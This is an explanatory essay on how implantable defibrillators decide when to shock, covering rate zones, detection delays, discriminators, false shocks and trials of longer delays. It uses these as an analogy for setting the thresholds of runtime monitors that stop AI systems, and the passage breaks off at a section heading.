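# Implantable Defibrillator Detection Settings and Intervention Thresholds for AI Systems

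## How an implanted defibrillator decides when to shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device, usually placed under the skin below the collarbone, that monitors the heartbeat through wires in the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms with electricity. The first patient received one in February 1980; that version could recognise only one lethal rhythm and had no adjustable settings (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*). Modern devices have many settings, which a clinician chooses long before an emergency. The patient may be unconscious within seconds when one occurs, so the device has to act alone. The two most important settings are the trigger threshold and the detection delay. The trigger threshold is the level of measured evidence at which an automated system acts, which in an ICD mainly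 means a heart rate. The detection delay is how long that evidence must persist before the system acts.

Anyone who builds an automatic stop for an AI system faces the same choice. A runtime monitor (a program that watches the system while it works and can warn, block or stop it) often has to act on incomplete evidence before a person can review it. A monitor that acts on weak evidence will halt a lot of harmless work, while one that waits for strong evidence will sometimes act after the damage is done.

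### Three fast rhythms

The electrical signal for a normal heartbeat starts in the upper chambers, the atria, and travels to the lower chambers, the ventricles, which pump blood to the lungs and the body. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), chaotic electrical activity makes the ventricles quiver. Circulation stops, and without treatment the patient usually dies within minutes. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm that also starts in the ventricles, but the beats are organised and still move some blood. An episode of VT may stop by itself, sometimes before the patient notices, or it may turn into VF.

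Supraventricular tachycardia (SVT) covers the fast rhythms that arise above the ventricles. It includes sinus tachycardia, such as the normal fast pulse during exercise, and atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver and send irregular beats to the ventricles. SVT is seldom lethal, but it is the most common cause of false treatment. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) compares two large trials in which atrial fibrillation was the leading cause, followed by other kinds of SVT.

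Heart rate helps considerably in distinguishing these rhythms because SVT is rarely as fast as VF, but their ranges overlap. The *2015 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/SOLAECE expert consensus statement* (Wilkoff, Fauchier and colleagues, 2016), joint guidance from four heart-rhythm societies, cites a trial in which about half of the SVT episodes ran faster than 170 beats per minute and a few reached 250. VT can be as slow as the pulse of a person exercising, so any cut-off the clinician sets will leave some fast SVT above it and some slow VT below it.

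Rate has a second weakness: it is only an indirect measure of whether enough blood is reaching the brain. In *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues (2023) point out that this flow also depends on how strong the heart is, how the electrical wave spreads through the ventricles and what the body needs at the time. They regard a direct check on the circulation as the ideal test and discuss blood-pressure sensors that could provide one, but for now the device works from electrical signals.

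### From sensed beat to shock

Electrodes in the right ventricle pick up a small voltage with each beat, and the device measures the interval since the previous beat. Every later step uses these intervals. *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* (Zanker, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), a manufacturer's own account, describes how the circuit handles signals of very different sizes. It ignores all signals for 135 milliseconds after each sensed beat, then responds only to large ones. Its detection threshold then falls steadily to a nominal minimum of 0.6 millivolts, so that it can still pick up the small, ragged signals of VF. The measured intervals can be wrong if the device counts signals that are not heartbeats (oversensing) or misses real heartbeats (undersensing).

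The device next sorts each interval into a heart-rate zone. It treats the rhythms it detects in a therapy zone and only records those in a monitor-only zone. For example, the trial protocol *Prospective study of continuous rhythm monitoring* puts intervals shorter than 250 milliseconds (faster than 240 beats per minute) in the VF zone, those from 250 to 320 milliseconds (about 188 to 240 beats per minute) in the VT zone, and those from 321 to 400 milliseconds in a monitor-only zone.

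The device counts short intervals because a single one may come from just one early beat. A minute has 60,000 milliseconds, so at 200 beats per minute each beat lasts 300 milliseconds. Twelve such beats take 3.6 seconds, eighteen take 5.4 seconds and thirty take 9 seconds.

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Length of one beat | 12 beats | 18 beats | 30 beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 333 ms | 4.0 s | 6.0 s | 10.0 s |
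| 200 | 300 ms | 3.6 s | 5.4 s | 9.0 s |
| 240 | 250 ms | 3.0 s | 4.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 300 | 200 ms | 2.4 s | 3.6 s | 6.0 s |

A delay measured in beats therefore shortens as the rhythm speeds up, which is convenient, because the fastest rhythms usually leave the least time.

Clinicians often write the setting as "30 of 40". The device looks at the 40 most recent intervals and declares an arrhythmia once 30 of them are shorter than the cut-off. If every interval is short, this happens at the thirtieth, but up to ten can be long without preventing detection. The tolerance is meant for VF, because its signals vary so much in size that the device is likely to miss some, and each missed beat turns two short intervals into one long one. With ten long intervals in the window, detection at 200 beats per minute takes more than 12 seconds instead of 9. The older settings of 12 of 16 and 18 of 24 also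 require three quarters of the intervals to be short, so moving between settings changes only how long the rhythm must last.

In the VT zone, Medtronic's devices require consecutive fast intervals, and a single long one resets the count to zero, according to Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators*. Boston Scientific's devices open an episode and start a timer when eight out of ten intervals are fast. The timer resets if fewer than six of the latest ten are fast. At 200 beats per minute, eight intervals take 2.4 seconds, so a timer of about 6.5 seconds gives roughly the same total wait as a count of 30.

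When the count or timer is complete, the device may apply a discriminator, a test that separates VT from SVT using features of the rhythm other than rate. An onset test checks how suddenly the episode began, since VT usually starts abruptly while an exercising heart speeds up gradually. A stability test checks how regular the rhythm is, because atrial fibrillation produces an uneven ventricular rhythm and most VT is even. This test becomes unreliable above about 170 beats per minute, where conducted atrial fibrillation becomes more regular. A shape test compares the electrical waveform with a stored sample of the patient's normal beat. SVT tends to match the sample because it travels down the normal path, whereas VT starts elsewhere and usually doesn't match. Devices with a wire in the atrium can also compare atrial and ventricular rates. If the ventricles are beating faster than the atria,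 the rhythm is almost certainly coming from the ventricles, a pattern seen in more than 80% of VT according to Wilkoff and colleagues.

These tests can disagree. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* describes an episode in which the onset test indicated VT while the stability and shape tests indicated SVT, and the device withheld treatment. As the rhythm continued, its shape changed and it became more regular, and the device reclassified it as VT and began treatment. Boston Scientific's devices treat a rhythm once it meets the rate and duration criteria, unless a discriminator blocks treatment. Above a programmable rate limit, they skip the discriminators.

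Treatment for VT generally starts with antitachycardia pacing (ATP), a short burst of rapid pacing pulses meant to end VT without a shock. A common burst has eight pulses, spaced at 88% of the interval between the patient's own beats. At 200 beats per minute, the pulses are 264 milliseconds apart and the burst lasts about two seconds. The pulses arrive slightly ahead of the tachycardia and can break the loop of current that sustains it. Patients seldom find pacing uncomfortable, but a shock has been compared to a kick in the chest, according to NHLBI's *how do defibrillators work*, a page from the US government's heart and lung institute.

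Before the device can deliver a shock, its battery must charge a capacitor. In one teaching case from the American College of Cardiology, charging to 35 joules took 6.2 seconds. In an episode that Thøgersen and colleagues reproduce, charging took 8.4 seconds, and the device tried pacing during the first 1.5 seconds. Charging slows as the battery runs down.

The rhythm may end while the device charges, so most devices check again before they fire. The case report *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* describes one version, which examines the next five beats after charging. Engineers call a shock noncommitted if it depends on this check and committed if it goes ahead regardless. The check can allow an unnecessary shock or cancel a necessary one. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* reports a man who received a 36-joule shock even though his tachycardia had stopped by itself during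 charging and neither the device nor its wire had malfunctioned. In the episode with the 8.4-second charge, undersensing made VF look like a normal rhythm, and the device cancelled a shock that the patient needed.

With a count of 30, a steady rhythm at 200 beats per minute leads to a shock after about 16 to 19 seconds. Counting takes 9 seconds, charging takes 6 to 8, and the last check takes one or two. Real cases can take longer. In *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance*, 24 seconds passed between the start of VF and the first shock.

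### Inappropriate and unnecessary therapy

A device can treat a patient who did not need it in two ways. Inappropriate therapy is pacing or a shock delivered because the device misidentified something else, such as atrial fibrillation or electrical noise from a broken wire, as a ventricular tachyarrhythmia. Unnecessary therapy is treatment of a correctly identified ventricular arrhythmia that would have ended harmlessly by itself if the device had waited longer. Noordman and colleagues cite an estimate that about 35% of ventricular tachycardia episodes end without treatment.

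Studies define "inappropriate" therapy differently, so the rates they report are hard to compare without checking the definitions. Wilkoff and colleagues, for example, count treatment of short ventricular runs that end on their own as inappropriate, and they call any therapy that different settings could have prevented "avoidable."

A cardiologist can usually recognise inappropriate therapy afterwards from the recording stored in the device. Unnecessary therapy is much harder to identify in a single patient, because the treatment ended the episode and nobody can know what the rhythm would have done next. Researchers identify it mainly by comparing groups of patients whose devices waited for different lengths of time. *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) observes that patients who avoid a needless shock because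 their device waited have no way of knowing it.

### Error rates and rare events

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which the system acts, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases in which it does not. The probability that a particular alarm is genuine depends on both rates and on the base rate, the proportion of all cases that are dangerous.

Emergencies that an ICD needs to treat are rare, and harmless fast rhythms are much more common. The Dutch guideline *Management of radiation oncology patients with a pacemaker or ICD* uses data from a group of patients who had already had ventricular arrhythmias, 47% of whom needed the device at least once in eight years. If those events were spread evenly over time, the chance of therapy in any six-week period would be about 0.7%.

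Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of patients has 1,000 episodes of fast heartbeat, of which 20 are dangerous. A device with a false-negative rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 10% would treat 19 of the 20 dangerous episodes and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so 84% of its 117 treatments would be false. Catching the one missed emergency would hardly change that proportion, but cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would leave about 10 false treatments and 19 correct ones.

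In general, if d is the share of episodes that are dangerous, m the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of treatments that are justified = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f].

When d is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is very small too.

Some ICDs have a safety timer that overrides the discriminators, so the device treats any fast rhythm that lasts long enough, in case the SVT label was a mistake. Wilkoff and colleagues cite a study in which an override after three minutes delivered inappropriate therapy in 10% of SVT episodes. They note that SVT is so much more common than VT that an override shorter than five to ten minutes mainly or exclusively treats SVT. They advise turning the feature off, or setting it to minutes, unless there is a specific reason to use it.

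### When acting is worth it

A high share of false alarms does not by itself mean that the threshold is too low. That depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the benefit of acting on a real danger and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so the system should act when

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

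If the benefit of a needed treatment (B) is nine times the harm of an unneeded one (C), the system should act whenever the probability that treatment is needed exceeds 10%. If B is 99 times C, the threshold falls to 1%. In the invented example, 19 of 117 treatments were justified, about 16%, so treating all 117 is worthwhile if B is more than about 5.2 times C. Many patients would accept that trade-off, since B may be a life and C a painful shock. The manufacturer MicroPort's *Tech Corner* (2018) also ranks preserving life above treating only when required.

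The rule also explains why devices usually try pacing before a shock. Pacing causes little pain, so it has a lower C than a shock, and a lower C justifies acting on weaker evidence. Its C is still above zero because pacing can turn a stable VT into a faster one or into VF.

The decision to shock depends heavily on which rhythms count as dangerous. Suppose the evidence makes VT and SVT equally likely. If 35% of VT episodes end harmlessly, the probability that this episode needs treatment is 0.5 × 0.65, or about 33%. B must then exceed roughly twice C, whereas it would only have to exceed C if every VT were counted as dangerous. The inequality also compares acting now with not acting at all, but a device can wait a few seconds and check again. Observing more beats makes p more accurate, but if the patient is in VF, B falls during the wait.

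### Three different adjustments

Clinicians who want fewer false treatments can raise the rate limit, lengthen the delay or improve the discriminator. These changes affect different episodes. Suppose a device has no discriminator and treats any rhythm above 170 beats per minute after 12 beats. It would start treatment within about four seconds for atrial fibrillation at 185 beats per minute that lasts twenty minutes, for VT at 210 that would stop by itself after six seconds, and for VT at 180 that would continue until something stopped it.

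Raising the limit to 200 beats per minute prevents inappropriate treatment of the atrial fibrillation. The device still treats the brief VT unnecessarily, because that VT is faster than 200, and it does not treat the persistent VT, however long it lasts.

Suppose the clinician instead keeps the limit at 170 and requires 30 beats. At 210 beats per minute, 30 beats take 8.6 seconds, and the brief VT ends before then. The device still treats the persistent VT, about six seconds later than before. It also still treats the atrial fibrillation, which lasts twenty minutes, far longer than any beat count would take.

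A good shape test would probably withhold treatment from the atrial fibrillation and allow it for the persistent VT, a better result than either of the other changes gives. But it would also let the device treat the six-second VT, because it would correctly identify that rhythm as VT. A discriminator can reduce inappropriate therapy, but it doesn't show whether a real VT is about to end.

The discriminator also has a threshold. Boston Scientific's shape test scores how closely a beat resembles the stored sample, with a nominal cut-off of 94%. Lowering the cut-off makes the device label more rhythms as SVT, which spares more patients a false shock but, as Zanker and colleagues note, makes the device less sensitive to VT. Adding a discriminator can reduce both error rates at once because it gives the device information that rate and duration don't contain, but adjusting its cut-off lowers one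 error rate while raising the other.

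## Early devices and the harm done by false shocks

Michel Mirowski, a cardiologist in Baltimore, began designing an implantable defibrillator in the late 1960s, after his mentor died suddenly from an arrhythmia. His first version, which he tested in dogs, measured blood pressure inside the right ventricle and charged when the pressure disappeared. This was close to the direct check on circulation that cardiologists still want, but the sensor proved unreliable, so the team switched to electrical signals. Some leading experts thought the project misguided. *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8* recounts that Bernard Lown, whose waveform was then the standard for defibrillation, argued in 1972 that the rare patient with frequent VF was better off in a coronary care unit on effective drugs.

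Surgeons at Johns Hopkins Hospital implanted the first device in 1980. It recognised VF from the shape of the electrical signal. The signal rests at a flat baseline between normal beats but almost never does in VF, so the device measured how much time the signal spent at baseline. The next model, the AID-B, also measured the heart rate and acted only when the rhythm met both criteria. King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues (1985) reported in *The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation of the automatic implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* that the first shock came 10 to 30 seconds after the arrhythmia began. If that shock failed, the device could deliver three more, and it then needed 35 seconds without fibrillation before it could begin a new series.

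The first devices delivered only committed shocks, which they could not cancel once charging began. Because the settings were fixed, doctors had to choose the rate criterion beforehand, allowing for how high the patient's heart rate might rise during exercise.

In 1987, according to Leong and colleagues, researchers showed in 22 patients that ATP could end VT. Programmable detection rates arrived in 1988, and by the early 1990s a doctor could set pacing for one rate zone and shocks for another. Newer devices could also cancel a shock, and their stored records showed how often they detected a fast rhythm without treating it. *Changing trends in therapy delivery with a third generation noncommitted implantable defibrillator* (1993) followed 34 patients for an average of about a year. Their devices detected VT or VF 26,569 times, roughly twice a day per patient, but treated only 6% of those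 detections. The great majority were atrial fibrillation, electrical noise or short runs of VT that ended on their own.

### Why the first devices acted fast

The first recipients had little to lose from a false shock. *Automatic defibrillation in man* (1981) describes nineteen people who had each survived several cardiac arrests that treatment had failed to prevent. Together they had 47 more episodes of malignant arrhythmia during an average follow-up of six months. The Cleveland patient whom King-Rankine and colleagues describe had needed more than twenty shocks from temporary equipment in a single day. A fast rhythm in these patients was quite likely to be lethal, so p in the inequality p > C / (B + C) was high. The benefit of a correct shock, B, was a life, and the harm of a false one, C, appeared to be a moment of pain.

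The early evidence about the harm done by shocks was reassuring. Mirowski, Mower and Reid reported that awake patients tolerated the discharges well, and autopsies on patients who later died found that the device had not damaged the heart. The Cleveland patient felt something suddenly strike his chest, which his doctors recorded as "a painful but tolerable event". Missed emergencies looked like the bigger problem, because in Mirowski's series the device recognised and corrected only 14 of the 17 malignant arrhythmias that doctors induced to test it.

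Doctors also thought waiting was dangerous, because VF stops the circulation at once and they expected a heart starved of blood to become harder to defibrillate with every second. In *The Defibrillation Conundrum*, Clementy, Bodin and colleagues (2021) still make a similar argument, that the first shock should be strong enough because it arrives before the patient's circulation has deteriorated too far. Charging already took several seconds, so few people wanted to delay the shock further by counting more beats.

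Experience tended to confirm the policy, because a patient who survived after a shock for VT seemed to owe their life to it, even if the VT would have stopped on its own. Poole, Johnson and colleagues (2008) write in *Prognostic Importance of Defibrillator Shocks in Patients with Heart Failure* that doctors commonly reacted to a shock with relief that the device had averted a sudden death. Clementy and colleagues write that doctors over-treated patients to protect them, but above all to reassure themselves.

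Two large trials, MADIT II (published in 2002) and SCD-HeFT (2005), later found that defibrillators also prolonged life in people with weak hearts who had never had a sustained ventricular arrhythmia. Doctors call this use primary prevention, and guidelines soon made it standard care. Most of these patients do not need a shock for years, if ever. In SCD-HeFT, two thirds received no known shock of any kind during a median follow-up of nearly four years. Because dangerous rhythms are rarer in these patients, a larger share of detections will be false alarms under the same settings.

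### How often devices shocked the wrong rhythm

The best-known figures come from three groups of patients. Two groups were in the trials just mentioned, and the third was treated in ordinary practice at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, where Johannes van Rees and colleagues reviewed the records of people who received devices between 1996 and 2006. The last column gives a hazard ratio, which compares death rates at the same point in follow-up. A value of 2 means that patients who had received an inappropriate shock were dying at twice the rate of those who had not.

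| Group | Patients | Follow-up | Had an inappropriate shock | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADIT II | 719 | about 21 months | 83 (11.5%) | 2.29 |
| SCD-HeFT | 811 | 45.5 months | 141 (17.4%) | 1.98 |
| Leiden | 1,544 | 41 months | 204 (13%) | 1.6 after the first shock |

In MADIT II, reviewers examined the stored recording of every shock episode. *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks in MADIT II* (Daubert, Zareba and colleagues, 2008) reports that 184 of the 590 episodes, or 31%, were inappropriate. Atrial fibrillation triggered 44% of these, other supraventricular tachycardias 36%, and sensing faults 20%. Doctors had switched on the stability test in only 17% of the patients who received inappropriate shocks, compared with 36% of the others. According to *A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks*, nine patients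 had more than five inappropriate episodes and one had sixteen.

SCD-HeFT is the more surprising case because its designers had tried to avoid inappropriate shocks with programming they described as deliberately conservative. The device had a single therapy zone starting at 188 beats per minute, required 18 of 24 beats to be fast and delivered no pacing. Even so, slightly more than half of the 269 patients who were shocked received at least one inappropriate shock. This may be partly because Poole and colleagues also classed shocks as inappropriate if they arrived after a short run of VT had ended. The 18-of-24 requirement also did little to prevent shocks for atrial fibrillation, which easily lasts that long.

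The American College of Cardiology's summary of the Leiden study, *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (2011), gives a cumulative rate of false shocks of 7% after one year, 13% after three and 18% after five. SVT caused about three quarters of these shocks. According to NEJM's summary, van Rees and colleagues found no evidence that false shocks had become less common as devices improved.

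### Pain, fear and injury to the heart

A person in VF is usually unconscious when the shock arrives, but a person with SVT is often awake and may have felt well. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* cites research in which adults who had received inappropriate shocks perceived more pain, and thought more about having the device switched off, than adults who had received only appropriate ones. Anxiety and depression also rise with the number of shocks. About 5% of all recipients feel phantom shocks, which the device never delivered, according to *Incidence and predictors of phantom shocks in implantable cardioverter defibrilator recipients* (2013).

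A patient who has the device switched off because of false shocks also loses its protection against ventricular fibrillation (VF). False alarms can therefore cause missed emergencies. Simply comparing the pain of one shock with one life saved leaves out this harm.

The shock also affects the heart muscle. Clementy and colleagues write that a strong electric field opens tiny pores in cell membranes, which lets potassium leak out and can overload the cells with calcium. The muscle may then contract weakly for a time, a condition called stunning. They cite a Japanese team that measured ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, before and after test shocks. Ejection fraction fell only in patients whose hearts were already weak. It was still low after five minutes but had recovered within four hours. Higher-energy shocks had larger effects. Such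 a brief injury would leave little for a pathologist to find, so these results are compatible with Mirowski's clean autopsies.

The effect may occasionally be fatal. In a study of 68 sudden deaths among ICD patients, also cited by Clementy and colleagues, 29% followed a shock after which the heart had an electrical rhythm but no longer pumped. Such deaths are most common in severe, terminal heart failure, so it's hard to know how many of these patients would have survived without the shock.

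### Do shocks cause deaths or mark sicker patients?

Mortality was higher after inappropriate shocks in all three groups. If the shocks caused those deaths, C is much larger than the early doctors assumed. If one false shock in a hundred killed the patient (an invented figure) and every needed shock saved a life, B would be 100 times C, and the device should still shock whenever the probability of danger exceeded about 1%. Even that risk of death would not justify withholding a shock from someone who is probably in VF, but it would make every avoidable false shock a serious matter.

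The alternative explanation is that people who receive shocks were already more likely to die. Atrial fibrillation is the obvious candidate, because it both triggers false shocks and worsens heart failure. The reviewer for the American College of Cardiology favoured this explanation for the Leiden results and doubted that a single shock could injure the heart enough to raise the risk of death by 60%.

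Atrial fibrillation at enrolment does not fully explain the SCD-HeFT result, though. It was present in 26% of patients who later received an inappropriate shock and 15% of those who did not. Even if it tripled the risk of death, that difference would raise mortality in the first group by only about 17%, far short of the near doubling that Poole and colleagues found. Atrial fibrillation that developed after enrolment could explain more of the increase, as could a general decline in health that led to both the fast rhythm and the death.

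In the raw SCD-HeFT data, patients who received only inappropriate shocks died less often (10 of 87, or 11.5%) than those who received no shock (86 of 542, or 15.9%). The first group was younger, with a median age of 54 against 61, and about half as likely to have heart failure caused by coronary disease. The hazard ratio of 1.98 appears only after a statistical model adjusts for such differences and for the timing of each shock. It also draws on patients who received both kinds of shock. When Poole and colleagues disregarded shocks in the last 24 hours of life, the ratio fell to 1.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 2.50, which just includes 1, or no effect.

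If inappropriate shocks are themselves harmful, patients who receive more of them should be more likely to die. In Leiden, the risk of death rose with each further inappropriate shock, reaching 3.7 times the baseline after five. In SCD-HeFT, further inappropriate shocks brought no detectable increase in risk. The Leiden pattern could also have another explanation, because patients with frequent, fast atrial fibrillation will receive more shocks and may also be sicker.

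A better test compares false shocks that have different causes. A broken wire can trigger a shock in a patient whose heart rhythm is normal, so it is a much weaker indicator of the state of the heart than atrial fibrillation is. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* summarises a comparison of this kind by Kleemann and colleagues. Patients who received several shocks for atrial fibrillation had a worse prognosis, but those who received a single such shock, or shocks from a failed wire, did not. This is probably the best evidence in the older literature that the underlying illness affects prognosis more than the shocks do.

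Patients with broken wires may start out healthier than average, which could hide a modest harm from the false shocks. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Simpson, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) lists younger age, better everyday functioning and fewer other illnesses among the factors that various studies have linked to wire failure.

The main evidence that shocks themselves raise the risk of death comes from comparing them with pacing. In *Shocks burden and increased mortality in implantable cardioverter-defibrillator patients*, Larsen, Evans and colleagues (2011) found that shocks were still associated with a higher risk of death after adjusting for each patient's expected mortality with the Seattle Heart Failure Model, a standard risk calculator. Patients treated only with pacing had a hazard ratio of 0.73 compared with untreated patients, which suggests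 that the arrhythmia itself did not kill the patients who were shocked. However, the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.57, so paced patients could have done much better than untreated ones or considerably worse. Doctors also tend to reserve pacing for slower, more organised rhythms, and patients with the fastest rhythms may have the most serious heart disease.

A later analysis pooled 5,516 patients from five trials to separate the effect of the rhythm from that of the treatment more carefully. The American College of Cardiology's *Survival After ICD Shocks* (2021) reports that neither inappropriate shocks alone nor appropriate treatment for slower VT alone had a significant association with death. Treatment for VF or for VT of at least 200 beats per minute did, with hazard ratios of 2.25 and 2.62 depending on whether the patient had also been treated for slower VT. If the electricity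 itself were the main cause of death, false shocks should have been dangerous too. The pooled result makes it more likely that shocks are mostly a sign of sicker patients, although it can't rule out that they do a little harm, or more in the weakest hearts.

None of these studies could show what would have happened to the same patients without the shocks. Statistical adjustment accounts only for measured differences, and a heart can deteriorate unrecorded in the weeks before a shock. Researchers can't ethically give false shocks to patients at random, but they can assign detection settings at random. The groups then start out equally sick on average, so any difference in deaths beyond chance must come from the settings. The MADIT-RIT trial later used this design and recorded fewer deaths with less reactive settings. That reduction could have come from less pacing as well as from fewer shocks.

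## Trials that made the device wait a few seconds longer

Results from the early defibrillator trials hinted that devices were treating many arrhythmias that would not have been fatal. Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues (2014), in *State of the art of ICD programming*, note that in MADIT II and SCD-HeFT the devices delivered two to three times as many correct treatments for VT or VF as there were cardiac arrests among the patients without a device. The comparison is rough because one patient can have several treatments, but the trials assigned devices at random, so the two groups should have been about equally prone to lethal rhythms.

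A later trial, PainFREE Rx II, compared pacing with shocks as the first treatment for fast VT. In the shock group, 34% of the detected episodes ended while the capacitor was charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. A device that waited a few seconds longer before acting might therefore not need to treat such episodes.

Four of the studies that followed compared these settings:

| Study | Patients | Assigned at random? | Settings tested | Compared with |
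|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 900 | Yes | 18 of 24 beats above 200 per minute; 16 beats in a VT zone starting at 150 or lower | Each doctor's own choice |
| PREPARE | 700, plus 689 controls | No | 30 of 40 beats above 182 per minute | Doctors' choices in two earlier trials |
| RELEVANT | 324 | No | 30 of 40 beats | 12 of 16 beats |
| ADVANCE III | 1,902 | Yes | 30 of 40 beats | 18 of 24 beats |

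### Standard settings and historical controls

EMPIRIC, which enrolled patients in 2002 and 2003, tested whether adjusting the device to each patient had any benefit. A modern ICD has about 100 settings for detection and treatment, and doctors usually know little about how fast a new patient's VT will be. *A trial design for evaluation of empiric programming of implantable cardioverter defibrillators* (Morgan, Sterns and colleagues, 2004) describes a single package of settings that included more pacing, discriminators that worked at faster rates, and a count of 18 of 24 beats in the VF zone, which was longer than many doctors used. The trial included patients with and without a previous dangerous arrhythmia.

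The standard settings did at least as well as settings doctors chose for each patient. Devices shocked 22.3% of ventricular episodes with the standard settings and 28.7% with the individual ones. For SVT and other false detections, the figures were 11.9% and 26.1%. Rates of fainting and death did not differ significantly over a year.

The percentages may overstate the package's benefit. Morgan and colleagues had pointed out beforehand that a group with many harmless, unshocked episodes would show a low percentage even if its patients received many shocks. They therefore also planned to measure the time to each patient's first shock, which hardly changed (hazard ratio 0.95). The clearest benefit was that fewer patients had five or more shocks (3.8% against 7.0%). EMPIRIC was also a poor test of waiting, because the package changed many settings at once and treated VT at rates as low as 150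 beats per minute, a limit its designers chose to err on the side of treatment.

The 700 patients in PREPARE had weak hearts but no history of sustained ventricular arrhythmia, so their doctors could leave slower rhythms untreated. The device recorded rhythms between 167 and 182 beats per minute without treating them. Above 182, it required 30 of 40 beats to be fast before treating, tried pacing first for regular rhythms up to 250, and used discriminators up to 200. *Strategic programming of detection and therapy parameters in implantable cardioverter-defibrillators reduces shocks* (2008) reports that 9% of these patients received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of the controls. Rates of untreated VT and of fainting caused by an arrhythmia were similar in the two groups.

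The controls were 689 comparable patients whose doctors had chosen the settings, drawn from EMPIRIC and an earlier trial called MIRACLE ICD. The researchers first planned to use only MIRACLE ICD patients, who all had advanced heart failure, but found during enrolment that their own patients were healthier. They added the EMPIRIC patients to make the groups more alike. This probably helped, though it could not balance differences that nobody measured.

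Historical controls can also hide a harm, or make one appear where there is none, if their data were collected differently from the trial's. PREPARE asked patients to note every faint and dizzy spell in a diary. MIRACLE ICD relied on what patients remembered at their next visit, and EMPIRIC collected only adverse events linked to the device or the procedure. Faints in the control group were therefore more likely to go unrecorded. This should have made the new settings look worse, so it is mildly reassuring that they did not.

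PREPARE's main result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The study combined shocks, arrhythmic faints and untreated symptomatic arrhythmias into one "morbidity index", which fell from 0.69 to 0.26 events per patient-year. The control data used to plan the study contained 347 shocked ventricular episodes and only four arrhythmic faints in 503 patient-years. If faints had become ten times as common, the index would have been only about 0.07 higher, and the new settings would still have appeared far better.

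RELEVANT came closer to isolating the effect of the delay. Gasparini, Menozzi and colleagues (2009), in *A simplified biventricular defibrillator with fixed long detection intervals*, studied people who had heart failure not caused by coronary disease and had never had a sustained ventricular arrhythmia. All had a defibrillator that also paces both ventricles to make them contract together. In 164 patients, the device always required 30 of 40 beats to be fast. The other 160 had different Medtronic models, which required 12 of 16. The first group received 22 shocks and the second 59, and fainting and death were no more common in the first group. Hospital admissions for heart failure were also lower in that group, with a hazard ratio of 0.38, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 0.98. The size of these effects is uncertain because the patients were not randomised and the models differed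 in other ways.

### Why a few seconds make so much difference

In RELEVANT, Gasparini and colleagues found that 90% of both ventricular and supraventricular episodes ended between the 13th and 29th beat, after the short count would have been complete but before the long one.

Suppose 100 episodes have lasted 12 beats and 90 of them will end before the 30th beat. A device that acts after 12 beats treats all 100, although at most ten need it. A device that waits for 30 beats treats only those ten. At 200 beats per minute, the extra wait is 5.4 seconds. In the inequality p > C / (B + C), waiting raises p, the probability that treatment is needed, from at most 10% to a much higher value. It also lowers B, the benefit of treatment, but only by the harm that 5.4 seconds of delay can do to the ten patients whose rhythm continues.

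For the ventricular episodes, the treatment the device withheld was unnecessary rather than inappropriate, so a discriminator could not have prevented it. The medical news service MDedge quotes Maurizio Gasparini, who led both RELEVANT and ADVANCE III, giving the same explanation, that the delay "allowed nonsustained events to self-terminate".

Noordman and colleagues' estimate that about 35% of VT episodes end without treatment may be compatible with the 90% figure, because the share depends heavily on when counting starts. Very short runs are common, so a study that counts every run of 13 beats will find that most episodes end by themselves. A study that counts only episodes long enough to trigger treatment will find a smaller share that do.

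According to MDedge, 66% of VF episodes in RELEVANT ended spontaneously within 30 beats, yet Clementy and colleagues write that VF rarely stops by itself. The two probably differ because devices classify a rhythm as VF when it is fast enough to fall in the VF zone. Morgan and colleagues estimate that about 81% of what devices detect as VF is really VT with a regular, uniform waveform. The RELEVANT figure therefore gives no reason to think that true fibrillation will stop if the device waits.

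Waiting also reduced false treatment of SVT. Atrial fibrillation can last for hours, but the ventricular rate varies during that time and may exceed the device's limit for only a few seconds. A device set to a longer count does not treat such short bursts.

Some patients can tolerate even a sustained VT for a while. A wearable defibrillator, worn like a vest, sounds a warning, and a conscious wearer can hold off the shock by pressing buttons. In *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026) describe a European registry in which 22 wearers did this 47 times. In 24 of those episodes, involving 12 patients, the rhythm was sustained VT. De Sensi and colleagues argue that a treated arrhythmia should not automatically count as a life saved.

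Pacing success rates can also include episodes that would have stopped without treatment. In PainFREE Rx II, pacing ended 73% of fast VT episodes. If 34% would have stopped anyway, as they did in the shock group, pacing itself ended only about 39 of the other 66 in every hundred, or 59%. Mastenbroek and colleagues put the success rate at 44% in ADVANCE III, where pacing came later and during charging. The trials differ in other respects, but one would expect some drop when the easiest episodes end by themselves before pacing starts.

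### The randomised test

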